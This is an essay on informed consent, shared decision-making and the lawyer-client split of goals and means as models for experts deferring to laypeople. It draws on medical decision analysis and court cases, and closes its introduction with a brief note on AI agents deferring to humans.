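# Informed consent and shared decision-making as models for experts who defer to laypeople

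## Why an expert should leave a choice to someone who knows less

Informed consent and shared decision-making are two models of how a professional should act for someone who knows less. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers all work under some version of them. The person they act for is the principal, whose values are meant to govern the choice. An expert defers when they could make a choice alone but leave it to the principal. Under informed consent, the expert discloses the relevant facts and may act only with the principal's permission. Under shared decision-making, they decide together, using the expert's evidence and the principal's priorities. Both models give the less informed party a say, often the final one. It is not obvious why they should, and for most of medicine's history doctors did not think patients should have that say.

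### An enlarged prostate

As men age, the prostate grows, and in some of them it squeezes the tube that carries urine out of the body. They wake at night, hurry to the toilet and feel that their bladder never fully empties. The condition is not cancer, and a surgeon can remove part of the gland or the man can wait and see.

Barry, Mulley and colleagues (1988), in *Watchful Waiting vs Immediate Transurethral Resection for Symptomatic Prostatism*, compared the two options for 70-year-old men with moderate symptoms. Their model followed such men month by month for 30 years through 17 states of health. They took the odds of moving between states from published studies, insurance claims and a survey of patients in Maine. Immediate surgery shortened life by 1.01 months on average, because a few men die of the operation. But a month of broken sleep is worth less than a good month, so the researchers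 also weighted each month by its quality. A month free of symptoms after surgery counted as 1, a month with moderate symptoms as 0.89, and death as 0. By this measure, surgery was better by 2.94 quality-adjusted months on average. Men lost 1.07 to the risk of the operation, but gained 3.95 from relief of their symptoms and only 0.06 from avoiding serious infections.

The recommendation depends on the 0.89, which did not come from patients. The team adapted it from an earlier paper that had not used patients' ratings either. The number can be read as the risk a man would take: if he rates his life with symptoms at 0.89, he would accept up to an 11% chance of death to be rid of them. Barry and colleagues suspected that most men with moderate symptoms would not accept nearly that much risk. Above a rating of 0.945, equivalent to accepting a 5.5% chance of death, waiting becomes the better choice,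 and for a man at 0.97 surgery is a net loss of 1.61 months. By contrast, tripling the death rate from surgery still left surgery slightly ahead for the man at 0.89. A surgeon who had every probability right could therefore still advise a man wrongly by misjudging how much he minds getting up at night. Barry and colleagues concluded that "patient preferences should be the dominant factor" in whether to recommend the operation.

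Actual patients differ in this way. Barry, Fowler and colleagues (1995), in *Patient reactions to a program designed to facilitate patient participation*, showed 421 men with the condition an interactive video about surgery and waiting, and recorded who had the operation within three months. The odds of surgery were seven times as high among men who rated their current symptoms negatively, and a fifth as high among men who felt negatively about the prospect of sexual problems afterwards. The confidence intervals are wide (2.9 to 16.6 for the first figure), but neither comes close to including no effect.

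The choice has since become more complicated. NHS England's *Making a decision about enlarged prostate (BPE)* (2023), a leaflet for patients, covers eight kinds of surgery. Comparing three of them with doing nothing is enough to show the trade-off. TURP is the standard operation from the 1988 model, HoLEP removes tissue with a laser, and Urolift holds the gland open with small implants.

| Out of every 100 men | Symptoms improve | Need another operation within 5 years | New problems with ejaculation | New problems with erection |
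|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30–50 | – | – | – |
| TURP | 70–90 | 10–15 | 50–80 | 5–10 |
| HoLEP | 90–95 | 1–5 | 75–85 | 5–10 |
| Urolift | 70–90 | 10–15 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

Studying this table further can't settle whether HoLEP or Urolift is better for a man whose anatomy suits both. The leaflet has a separate page for that, headed "What's important to you?", where he marks on a scale how much erections and ejaculation matter to him, and whether he would accept a longer recovery to avoid a second operation.

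### Questions of fact and questions of value

A doctor can judge better than a patient how many men in a hundred improve after an operation, which is a question of fact. But medical training gives the doctor no special authority on questions of value, such as whether sleeping through the night is worth losing ejaculation.

The line between facts and values is a little less clean than this suggests. How much a man minds his symptoms is also a fact, but it is a fact about him, and he is best placed to judge it. He can judge some things better than others, though. He knows what his nights are like now, but he has to guess what impotence would be like. He may guess wrong, or living with it may change his mind about what matters. Philosophers call the extreme cases transformative experiences, which nobody can fully grasp beforehand because they change the values one would use to judge them.

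A decision is preference-sensitive when it has more than one reasonable option and the best one depends on how the person values the outcomes. The idea grew out of research on this condition. According to *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation*, most decisions about prostate surgery in the 1980s depended on how the urologist, not the patient, valued the results. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Preference-sensitive care* gives early breast cancer as another example. Removing only the tumour spares the breast and leads to about the same survival as removing it, but can mean radiation and the risk that the cancer returns locally. A broken hip, by contrast, hurts badly, surgeons everywhere repair it, and almost no patient wants anything else.

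Writers disagree somewhat about what makes a decision preference-sensitive. *Dual equipoise shared decision making* ties it to missing evidence, with several options valid because none has proved superior. That fits some cases, but the breast cancer decision stayed preference-sensitive even though the trials were good. The trade-off between unlike outcomes seems to be what matters, and better evidence only describes that trade-off more exactly. *How to integrate individual patient values and preferences in clinical practice guidelines?* raises the objection that perhaps all decisions are preference-sensitive, since a patient can always choose to do nothing. The point is fair, since a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that nearly everyone else would accept, but it makes preference-sensitivity a matter of degree, highest where the intervention is risky, the benefit uncertain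 or the consequences lifelong.

Many patients find it hard to understand that their own preferences have any place in a medical decision, according to *Decision aids to prepare patients for shared decision making*.

### Whose decision counts as a decision

Nobody thinks an expert should defer to just any "yes" or "no". The person must be able to decide, and must decide freely.

The ability to decide is called decision-making capacity. *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, by the philosopher Schwan, uses the definition from clinical practice, under which people have capacity if they can understand the relevant information, appreciate their own situation, reason about the options and communicate a choice. A patient who can recite the survival figures but doesn't believe they apply to him does not appreciate his situation. Schwan illustrates capacity with two cancer patients, Jill and Jack,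 who both choose chemotherapy over palliative care. Only Jill's choice settles what the doctors should do, because she has weighed the options, while Jack has a cognitive impairment and grasps neither how much longer the treatment might let him live nor how much he would suffer.

Capacity is specific to a decision, so someone may be fit to choose a medication but not an operation. Schwan cites an analysis that found capacity lacking in 2.8% of healthy elderly adults and 26% of medical inpatients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes errors in either direction as serious, because a doctor who wrongly finds capacity fails to protect the patient, while one who wrongly denies it takes away the patient's power to direct their own life.

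Consent must also be voluntary. Coercion makes it involuntary, and most philosophers define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are, or should be, unless they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a harder case, which is relevant to every expert with power over a client. A doctor invites her patient to join a study she runs. She makes no threat, but the patient fears that his care will suffer if he declines. Many would still call his agreement involuntary, because the inequality between them makes the fear reasonable. Having no good alternative, however, does not make consent involuntary. If it did, a dying patient could never validly consent to an unpleasant drug that was the only hope.

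### Two reasons for deferring

One standard reason for leaving the choice to the patient is that it leads to a better result, because patients know their own values better than doctors do, even if they know less about medicine. Writers who give this reason usually follow John Stuart Mill. They argue that patients are typically the best judges of their own good and care about it far more than their doctors do, while doctors learn little in training about what a given patient wants from life outside the clinic. Asking the patient also guards against doctors who are careless or overconfident.

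The other reason is that the choice belongs to the principal, who has a right to make it, even badly. Since the 1970s, bioethicists have mostly explained this right in terms of autonomy, or self-government. Overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good is paternalism, which on this view can wrong them even when it leaves them better off.

The two reasons agree for the prostate patient, but they conflict when the principal would choose worse than the expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Some Jehovah's Witnesses believe that they must refuse a transfusion, but not that a forced one would damn them or damage their integrity. Forcing blood on such a person might save their life without ruining it, but would still plainly violate informed consent. The more common example, a Witness who simply refuses blood, shows that good values and good health are different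 things. It does not quite separate the two reasons, though, because he may be choosing well by his own values.

The usual arguments for deferring to a patient are weaker when he is mistaken about the facts. Suppose a capable adult refuses a safe operation that would prevent a moderate disability, only because he has misunderstood something, and there is no time to correct him. The operation would serve his own values, so the argument from better results favours going ahead. Autonomy, as bioethicists usually define it, also gives him little protection, since an uninformed refusal is hardly self-government. Yet medical practice forbids the staff to restrain him and operate. Some philosophers think that practice is wrong in cases like this, because it protects a "mere desire" and not a rational one. Others keep the rule and conclude that it must rest on something other than autonomy, or that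 autonomy here means something cruder, a domain in which a person has the final say whether or not he is informed.

Schwan distinguishes two things that are both called "autonomy". Authenticity is the fit between a choice and the person's deep commitments, and sovereignty is control over what is properly one's own to control. Chris, a Christian Scientist whose convictions forbid transfusions, arrives unconscious at an emergency room. He has made no decision to defer to, but authenticity is a reason to withhold the blood. Hugo has recently started a low-carb diet, and when a colleague offers to fetch him lunch, he asks for a hoagie. A salad would fit his commitment better, but sovereignty is a reason to bring the hoagie, because his lunch is his to choose. Schwan argues that capacity matters because people who have it will probably choose in line with their commitments, so respecting their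 control also respects their values. But they may not always do so, and Schwan warns that a rule of deferring to all capable patients and no others hides the cases where authenticity and sovereignty conflict.

The argument from better results therefore depends heavily on how well an expert can predict what the principal would want. If the expert could predict this better than the principal can choose it, the argument would favor not asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the prospect that patients may one day refuse treatment that a reliable algorithm or language model predicts they would be glad to have had. Only their right to decide would then count against treating them anyway. That right is a firmer basis for deferring, but it seems to require an expert to stand by while someone comes to harm through a misunderstanding. It also needs an account of which matters are a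 person's own, since nobody has a right to jump the queue for a donated organ, however autonomously they want to. For example, whether to have prostate surgery is more clearly a man's own decision than which witnesses his lawyer should call.

### From silence to consent

For most of medical history, doctors did not ask patients for consent. A Hippocratic text advised physicians to "Conceal most things from the patient", and one of Plato's characters mocked doctors who explained too much, since a sick man wants to get well, not to become a doctor. The medical ethicist Jay Katz, who wrote about this tradition in *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient*, called patient self-determination "a radical break with medical practices" that teachers had handed to students for more than two thousand years (quoted in Millenson, *As Shared Decision-Making Ails, AI May Save This Human Interaction*). The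 break came in the twentieth century. After the Nazi experiments, the Nuremberg Code made voluntary consent "absolutely essential" in research. Courts began to require disclosure in ordinary treatment, and from the 1970s bioethicists worked out what valid consent involves. *Shared Decision-Making Strategies for Best Care*, from the National Academy of Medicine, says a US presidential commission introduced the phrase "shared decision making" in 1982. Yet researchers complain, Millenson reports, that many doctors still think "Let's do this option, sound OK?" is a shared decision.

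### AI agents and five views of deference

Designers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, now face a version of the doctor's problem. They may build an agent to hand a decision to a human when it is unsure, even if that human understands the task much less than the agent does. Both reasons for deferring apply here too, since the human may know best what the work is for and may have a right to decide. The worry about the overconfident doctor also applies, and the human's veto is a safeguard in case the agent has misjudged what people want.

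Writers on the professions have defended five main views of how an expert should defer. Defenders of informed consent hold that the expert must lay out the facts and the patient must decide. A second view, more common in law, lets the client set the goals and leaves the means to the expert. Advocates of shared decision-making want expert and layperson to decide together, because neither knows enough alone. Some philosophers and doctors disagree with all three views and think the expert should sometimes decide, or at least steer, when a person would otherwise choose badly. Sceptics about consent would rely more on fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully in another person's interest, whatever that person has signed.

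## The view that the expert must inform and the patient must decide

Defenders of informed consent hold that the patient must have the capacity to decide and must choose freely. The doctor must also disclose the relevant facts, and the patient must understand them and authorise the treatment. Courts have argued mostly about how much a doctor must disclose, and philosophers about what counts as authorisation.

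The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, whose 1986 book shaped the debate, hold that a patient who authorises an operation takes responsibility for the choice and gives the surgeon permission to carry it out, which is more than going along with it. To do that, he needs enough information to act "with substantial autonomy" on his own values and beliefs (quoted in Spector-Bagdady and London, *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, 2025). His permission changes what others may do to him, since cutting into someone's chest without permission is a serious assault.

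Faden and Beauchamp distinguish truly authorising a procedure from giving consent that merely satisfies the rules of a hospital or a court. A mature teenager may authorise an operation even though the law does not recognise her consent, and an adult may sign a valid form without authorising anything.

### A signature and a decision

A 25-year-old woman in Newcastle signed two consent forms for the same heart operation, according to the High Court's judgment in *HQA v Newcastle-upon-Tyne Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2025). On the first, a registrar put her risk of death at around 20%. The hospital then cancelled the operation for lack of intensive care beds. On the morning of the rescheduled operation, her surgeon, who thought the registrar had overestimated the risk, had her sign a second form that put it at 5–10%, and he tore up the first. During the operation he accidentally cut her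 aorta, and she suffered a serious brain injury.

Someone who accepts a 20% risk will presumably accept a lower one, so the change of figure may not have mattered much, but the lack of time might have. Her lawyers argued that if the discussion had taken place earlier, she would have sought a second opinion and chosen a variant of the operation in which the surgeon prepares blood vessels in the groin beforehand in case of such an accident. In a note on the ruling, LexisNexis (2025) reports that the judge especially criticised the hospital trust for not arranging an outpatient appointment well in advance, at which she could have considered the risks without hurry.

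A patient can also withdraw consent. Shani Brown signed paperwork agreeing to possible surgery when she arrived at a Mississippi hospital to give birth in 2018. During labour her doctor announced an episiotomy, a cut that widens the vaginal opening. According to the legal filing, Brown answered "Please don't cut me", and the doctor cut her anyway without saying why. On the usual philosophical account, her signed consent was no longer valid once she had changed her mind. But the state's Supreme Court dismissed her case in August 2026. Experts interviewed for *Mississippi Supreme Court raises bar for patients to sue* (Paffenroth, 2026) said that similar suits could now become harder and more costly.

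### How much the doctor must disclose

Early American courts mainly considered whether the patient had agreed at all. In *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914), a woman said she had agreed only to an examination, but the surgeon removed a tumour. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that any sane adult may decide "what shall be done with his own body". That rule does little for a patient who agreed without knowing the risks.

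When courts began to consider how much doctors had to tell patients, most left the answer to the profession. In most American states, a doctor had to disclose whatever doctors customarily disclosed. British courts used the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., broke with this approach in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI typist with pain between his shoulder blades. His surgeon, William Spence, recommended removing part of a vertebra but did not mention that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother called to ask whether the operation was serious, Spence said "not anymore than any other operation". She signed a consent form after the operation. The next day Canterbury fell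 from his hospital bed. Within hours he could not move his legs, and nine years later he still needed crutches.

The judges doubted that doctors had a custom about disclosure. Witnesses who testified to one might be giving only their own opinions, and a habit of silence could be mistaken for a professional standard. More fundamentally, whether to tell a patient something is often not a medical question, so it cannot be decided by medical custom. They held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to find it significant. That depends on how bad and how likely the harm is, so a small chance of paralysis may qualify. A doctor need not mention that operations can cause infection, because most people know it. The judges considered requiring doctors to disclose whatever the individual patient would find significant, but thought this unfair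 to doctors, who could hardly know what that was. They ordered a new trial.

In *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), Australia's High Court kept the reasonable-person test but added that a doctor must disclose a risk if he knows, or should know, that the particular patient would find it significant. The patient in that case was already blind in one eye, and the undisclosed risk was blindness in the other. The UK Supreme Court adopted both parts of the test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015).

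Nadine Montgomery, who was diabetic and just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have large babies with broad shoulders. In 9–10% of cases the shoulders get stuck after the head has emerged, an emergency called shoulder dystocia. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, told her that the baby was large but did not mention this risk, although Montgomery had said more than once that she worried the baby was too big. McLellan testified that she would have explained the danger if Montgomery had asked about "exact risks". She did not raise it herself because serious harm to the baby was rare and, if she mentioned it, "then everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she thought was not in mothers' interests. The baby's shoulder got stuck during the birth. He was short of oxygen for up to 12 minutes and has cerebral palsy.

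The Scottish courts rejected the claim under the Bolam test because responsible doctors also kept quiet and the chance of grave injury was tiny (about 1 in 500 for nerve damage to the baby's arm and less than 1 in 1,000 for cerebral palsy or death). The Supreme Court replied that they should have looked at the risk of the baby getting stuck. Freeing a stuck baby can mean pushing him back into the womb or cutting through a joint in the mother's pelvis, and 11% of the mothers bleed heavily afterwards. Montgomery would have wanted to know about that, whatever happened to the baby. The judges added that no percentage can settle whether a risk is material.

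Lady Hale agreed, and suspected that McLellan's reason was a judgement that vaginal birth was "in some way morally preferable" rather than a purely medical one. Hale thought doctors must respect a woman's choice, whether she values a natural birth enough to run the risks or dislikes the risks enough to give it up.

Tailoring disclosure to each patient takes time. In *Informed Consent: Who knows what's best?*, the barristers Upadhyay and Holme (2026) doubt that a locum GP with five to ten minutes can get to know a patient properly. The judges in Montgomery's case had anticipated this complaint and answered that the law should make even hurried doctors pause.

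### When the doctor may stay silent

In an emergency, a doctor may treat an unconscious patient without asking. Patients may also choose not to hear about the risks.

A more contentious exception is therapeutic privilege, which lets a doctor withhold information that would itself seriously harm the patient. Spence said he kept silent because hearing about the risk might frighten patients away from surgery they needed, or upset them so much that the surgery went badly. The D.C. Circuit accepted that severe distress can sometimes justify silence, though nothing suggested that Canterbury was so fragile. But it did not allow doctors to withhold information to stop a patient from refusing treatment, because that exception might "devour the disclosure rule itself". The UK Supreme Court rejected McLellan's policy for the same reason.

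The distinction is sound but hard to enforce, because the doctor judges how the patient would react and the patient does not know there is anything to contest. The nocebo effect, in which expecting a symptom helps cause it, is a better reason to withhold information, because the disclosure directly causes the injury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers would let a doctor withhold some information if the effect was severe and unavoidable.

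### What a patient must prove in court

A patient who was not told of a risk can recover damages only if the risk came about and a warning would have changed the decision. To judge whether it would have, the D.C. Circuit asked whether a prudent person in the patient's position would have refused, because an injured patient can only guess what they would have done, and hindsight may colour that guess. This test fits awkwardly with the right to decide for oneself, because a patient with unusual but firm values might really have refused and would still lose if most people would have gone ahead.

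British courts ask what the particular patient would have done if warned of the risk. McLellan's own testimony settled this in Montgomery's case, since she said Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean. Under *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a patient can also succeed by showing that she would not have had the operation on that date, even if she might have had it later. The consent form can also help a claimant. *Extracting Informed Consent* (2024), in the Quarterly Medical Law Review, describes a case in which the form had grouped the risks to two nerves as "nerve damage". The judge held that injury to one of them was enough to prove causation.

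Claimants still often lose. In *Duce v Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust* (2018), a woman with chronic pain after a hysterectomy lost because gynaecologists at the time knew too little about that risk to warn of it, and because she would probably have had the operation anyway. In the High Court case *Julia Tosh v Vivek Gupta* (2025), a woman who suffered a rare but serious complication of routine haemorrhoid surgery also lost. *Informed consent and the temptations of hindsight* (Gold, 2025) describes the surgeon's consent process as thorough, though not perfectly documented. Bevan Brittan's *All eyes on consent laser focus on materiality* summarises a laser eye surgery case in which the judge held that a doctor need not have mentioned a very small risk that nobody could quantify in 2016.

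In 2026, Spain's Supreme Court came closer to treating a patient's loss of choice as an injury in itself. According to the lawyer Ferrer, in *El Supremo condena a indemnizar con 24.000 euros a un paciente*, the court awarded €24,000 for loss of opportunity to a patient whose doctors had not told him that his ultrasound treatment was experimental, although they had performed it without negligence.

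### Who draws up the list of options

Before a patient can choose between treatments, someone has to decide which ones to mention. The UK Supreme Court left much of that decision to the doctor in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (July 2023).

Mr McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital with chest pains. According to the court's press summary, his cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, did not mention anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. When she saw him, he was not in pain and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation close to the heart. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home. His family argued that if she had mentioned the drug, he would have taken it and lived. Some doctors would have prescribed it, but the court held that Labinjoh did not have to mention it, because a responsible body of medical opinion supported her. Doctors must disclose reasonable alternatives,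 but the Bolam test, which relies on such professional opinion, determines which alternatives are reasonable.

The judges gave the example of a patient with ten possible treatments, each supported by responsible doctors. If the patient's own doctor judges that only four are reasonable, and responsible doctors would support that judgment too, she must tell the patient about all four and not just the one she prefers, but she need not mention the other six.

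The family's lawyer objected that this "hollows out" the patient's right to choose, because a patient may never learn of an option he would have wanted. The judges answered that doctors would otherwise have to present treatments they thought clinically wrong, such as a drug that is dangerous alongside one the patient already takes. They also feared that a list of every possible treatment would make it harder for patients to understand the useful ones. *Disappointingly clinical*, an academic commentary on the case, argues that the ruling is inconsistent with Montgomery and could undo much of its progress.

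This answer works well for the dangerous drug, which no responsible doctor would offer that patient, but less well for treatments that other responsible doctors would offer. Two patients with the same illness and values may hear about different treatments depending on which doctor they see, and neither will know it. A man who would have chosen Urolift for his prostate cannot do so if his urologist has reasonably ruled it out and he has never heard of it.

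### Why a poor choice still counts

A patient cannot make a doctor provide a treatment the doctor considers inappropriate, but he can refuse any treatment. The case for informed consent is strongest when a patient refuses, because the right to refuse does not seem to depend on choosing well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two cancer checks that a doctor does without asking the patient. In one, he looks at a mole on the patient's cheek from across the desk. In the other, he examines the patient's testicles. The two checks interfere about equally with the patient's plans, but only the second is a serious wrong. It is wrong because of what the doctor does to the patient's body, not because of how well the patient would have reasoned about it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin observed that "I cannot move from my body," whereas he can always move out of a house if an architect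 ignores him and builds one he dislikes.

Another argument is that patients need a veto because they depend heavily on people who know far more than they do. Without one, they would be at the mercy of their doctor, even a kind and competent one. If hospitals honoured only sensible refusals, whoever judged which ones were sensible would be making the decision.

In practice, courts sometimes override a patient's refusal. *They Didn't Want to Have C-Sections* (Yurkanin and Maney, 2026) reports on two Florida women who had to attend court hearings by video while in labour because they had refused caesareans. Hospital staff said the refusals endangered the fetus. One of the women, Brianna Bennett, had been in labour for more than 24 hours when her baby's heart rate spiked during the hearing. The judge ordered the operation. Most accounts of consent make an exception when a refusal gravely endangers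 someone else, so the dispute is partly over whether a fetus counts as someone else. Lady Hale, by contrast, took the view in Montgomery's case that a pregnant woman who has capacity may take risks for her baby as well as herself.

### Permission without understanding

Patients' right to refuse treatment does not show that those who agree to it understand it. A homeowner can let a visitor in without asking what he plans to do there. If consent were only control over access to one's body, it would be hard to see why a doctor has to explain the treatment. Faden and Beauchamp answer that a patient who does not understand an operation has not authorised it. But many patients misunderstand what they agree to, so on this account a good deal of ordinary medicine may be unauthorised.

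Several philosophers reply that consent can be valid as permission even when the patient poorly understands what she is agreeing to. Gopal Sreenivasan argues that the doctor has done his part by giving the patient a real opportunity to understand. If she could have followed a simple explanation and did not try, it is hard to blame him. Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich argue that disclosure matters because it rules out fraud. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer hold that consent is valid if the doctor has treated the patient fairly.

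Both sides can explain why a doctor need not explain a disease to a patient who specializes in it. Faden and Beauchamp would say that she already understands it, while Millum and Bromwich could say that nobody could easily deceive her about it. The permission view has more trouble with a patient who misunderstands a serious risk after an excellent explanation. Her doctor has been fair and has deceived nobody, yet most people would expect him to try again. Defenders of the view can say that he owes her another attempt for other reasons, such as her welfare, and that her consent would be valid without it.

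That reply is plausible, but it makes consent a weaker safeguard than defenders of consent often suggest. Permission does not make poor treatment acceptable. Spector-Bagdady and London argue that a doctor who has good reason to think an AI tool is faulty cannot justify using it by asking the patient to agree. Permission also does not ensure that a treatment suits the patient. A man who agrees to prostate surgery without understanding that it will probably affect his ejaculation has permitted the operation, but he may have chosen the wrong treatment by his own values.

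## The view that the client sets the goals and the expert chooses the means

A client decides what a lawyer should try to achieve, and the lawyer mostly decides how. She does not need the client's permission for each question she asks a witness, as a surgeon needs a patient's permission for each operation. This requires less of the client than informed consent does, because someone who can't follow an argument about the rules of evidence may still know whether he would rather take money now or go to trial.

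In the United States, the division appears in the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association publishes and the states adopt in their own versions. Under Rule 1.2(a), as printed in the association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), a lawyer must "abide by a client's decisions concerning the objectives of representation" and consult the client about the means. The Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 1.2 Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority* lists the decisions that always belong to the client: whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

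Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to explain enough for the client to make informed decisions. Lawyers often fail to do this. CALI's *An Overview of the Prospective Client Interview*, part of an online textbook for law students, lists failure to communicate among the most common disciplinary complaints against lawyers.

A lawyer can consult a client without obeying him. *RPC 1.2*, a legal commentary, reads the rule as requiring a lawyer to consult the client before acting on a question of means, but the rule does not specify who decides if they still disagree. When a lawyer and client cannot agree about an expert, the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.2 Scope of Representation* advises the lawyer to ask whether she could still represent the client competently if she did as he wished, and says she may need to withdraw if she feels strongly about the matter.

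### Three convicted men and their lawyers

A jury convicted David Barnes of taking part in a 1976 knifepoint robbery, and a court assigned a lawyer, Michael Melinger, to handle his appeal. Barnes sent Melinger a list of arguments. Melinger rejected most of them, replied with seven he was considering, and eventually argued three. The appeal failed.

A federal appeals court thought Barnes's lawyer, Melinger, should have made every reasonable argument his client asked for. In *Jones v. Barnes* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Barnes could decide whether to appeal, but the Constitution did not entitle him to choose the arguments. The majority cited experienced appellate lawyers, who warn that weak arguments distract judges from strong ones, especially when a lawyer may have only 15 minutes to speak. Justice Blackmun agreed that Barnes had no constitutional right to choose, but thought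 that a lawyer was ethically obliged to give her best advice and then argue whichever reasonable points the client chose.

The defendant in *Florida v. Nixon* (2004) expressed no view on his lawyer's strategy. Nixon had described to the police in detail how he kidnapped and killed his victim. His public defender, Corin, offered a guilty plea in exchange for a life sentence, but the prosecutors insisted on seeking the death penalty. Corin decided to concede guilt at trial and concentrate on saving Nixon's life. According to the New York Times, he tried three times to discuss the strategy with Nixon, who neither agreed nor objected. Florida's highest court held that Corin needed explicit consent. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed, although a formal guilty plea would have required Nixon's consent (Oyez, 2004). A lawyer who has explained her strategy may thus go ahead if the client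 does not respond, whereas a surgeon could not treat a conscious patient's silence as permission to operate.

Prosecutors in Louisiana charged Robert McCoy with murdering his estranged wife's mother, stepfather and son. He insisted that he had been in another state and that corrupt police had killed them. The evidence against him included an emergency call in which his mother-in-law screamed his first name, and the gun police found on him when they arrested him. His lawyer, Larry English, concluded that McCoy could avoid a death sentence only if the defence admitted that he had killed the victims. McCoy was "furious" when English told him this two weeks before the trial. Two days before it began, he tried to dismiss English, but the judge refused. English told the jury that his client had "committed three murders", but argued that McCoy's mental state ruled out first-degree murder. McCoy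 then testified that he was innocent, and the jury returned three death verdicts.

In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial by six votes to three. Justice Ginsburg, who had also written the opinion in Nixon's case, accepted that English's plan was a reasonable way to avoid a death sentence. But a defendant might care more about not being known as the killer of his own family, or might prefer a tiny chance of acquittal to life in prison. McCoy's insistence on his innocence was therefore a choice of objective, and English had to respect it. Unlike Jerry Canterbury, the paralysed typist, who had to show that a warning would have made a difference, McCoy did not have to show that the admission had harmed him.

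Justice Alito, dissenting, pointed out that English could have complied with the ruling simply by saying nothing about who shot the victims and arguing only that McCoy lacked the necessary intent. The jury would still have understood that English was conceding the killings. Alito doubted that this would have respected McCoy's autonomy any more than an open admission did.

Alito is right that the two speeches would probably have had the same effect on the jury. But McCoy may have cared about what his own lawyer said of him in public as well as about the verdict, and if so, the difference mattered to him. English saw the admission as a means of keeping McCoy alive, but McCoy thought it gave up the one thing he wanted from the trial.

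The rule that clients set the goals and lawyers choose the means is hard to apply because clients can describe their goals in more or less detail. Barnes could have said that his objective was to have a court hear all his arguments. The lawyer has no means left to choose if every firm wish counts as an objective, but the client has little left to decide if the only objective is the best available sentence. The majority called McCoy's dispute one about the "fundamental objective" of his defence, so the distinction between goals and means seems to depend partly on how much is at stake for the client. Alito asked what would happen if a client insisted on contesting a previous conviction that the prosecution could easily prove, and the majority did not settle that question.

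### The case for dividing decisions this way

In a trial, a lawyer makes hundreds of decisions, some within seconds. Justice Brennan dissented in Barnes's case because he thought clients should choose which arguments to raise on appeal, but even he accepted that the lawyer must have the final say on most decisions during a trial. A client who had to approve each objection would slow the trial and probably make his own defence worse.

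The division also partly avoids the problem of people permitting things they do not understand. Barnes could want his conviction overturned without knowing how appellate judges read briefs, because it was Melinger who needed to know how to win the appeal. If the appeal failed because of poorly chosen arguments, the mistake would clearly be Melinger's.

Experts are not always right about means. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Louisiana did not allow evidence of diminished mental capacity unless the defendant had pleaded insanity, which McCoy had refused to do. English's argument about intent therefore faced a legal obstacle, though Alito replied that the state's highest court thought the jury could still have chosen second-degree murder. But the view requires only that lawyers choose means better than their clients would, and few people would have trusted McCoy to run his own defence.

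The client keeps the decisions that will affect his life most, such as whether to plead guilty. Guilty pleas produce well over nine in ten American criminal convictions, so for most convicted people the plea matters more than any courtroom tactic. A lawyer can still take that decision away by not telling the client about an offer. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), a man charged with driving without a valid licence never learned that prosecutors had offered him a deal with a 90-day sentence. He later pleaded guilty without a deal and got three years. The U.S. Supreme Court held that defence lawyers must tell their clients about formal plea offers.

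### When the means matter to the client

A lawyer usually chooses which witnesses to call. But if the best witness is her client's teenage daughter, the client may prefer to lose rather than have a prosecutor question his daughter. Brennan gave similar examples. A defendant may want to protect someone else, make an argument for political reasons or insist on his innocence when a technical point would be more likely to free him. Brennan wrote that the Constitution "does not require clients to be wise", though he thought a client who mainly wanted to stay out of prison would be wise to let his lawyer pick the two or three best arguments.

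Civil cases raise the same difficulty. McIntyre observes in a blog for practising lawyers that one client may worry more about her reputation than about the cost of a lawsuit, while another may find litigation so draining that it limits what the lawyer can do. A lawyer who demands every document from the other side may win more money, but the client may have to wait another two years for it.

The profession has long recognised this. The commentary in the Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.2* says that a clear distinction between objectives and means "sometimes cannot be drawn". It says the lawyer should decide technical and tactical questions but defer to the client about expense and harm to other people. This is sensible, but it changes the view. The client now decides some questions of means because they depend on what he values, which is also why a patient decides about prostate surgery. The distinction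 between ends and means is then only a rough guide to which questions depend on the client's values.

The lawyer also has to notice when a choice of means affects something the client cares about. A routine request for medical records might expose something her client has hidden from his wife, and she won't know that unless she asks him or he knows enough to object. The duty to consult helps, but the lawyer decides what is worth raising. Marcy Strauss, a law professor, thinks lawyers have sole authority over too many matters. She notes that lawyers were integral to developing informed consent for medicine, but that nobody has applied such a model to the legal profession.

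### How lawyers influence the goals

A client usually forms his goals after hearing what the law might give him. If his lawyer says a trial would be slow, expensive and unpredictable, he will probably want to settle. She may be right, but she may also have her own reasons to discourage a trial. Brennan pointed out that a defence lawyer on a flat fee earns nothing extra by prolonging a case, and that any lawyer may want judges and prosecutors to think well of her. He added that paying clients can agree with a lawyer at the start how much control they will have, or avoid lawyers who will not take direction. A poor defendant usually has to accept the lawyer the court assigns.

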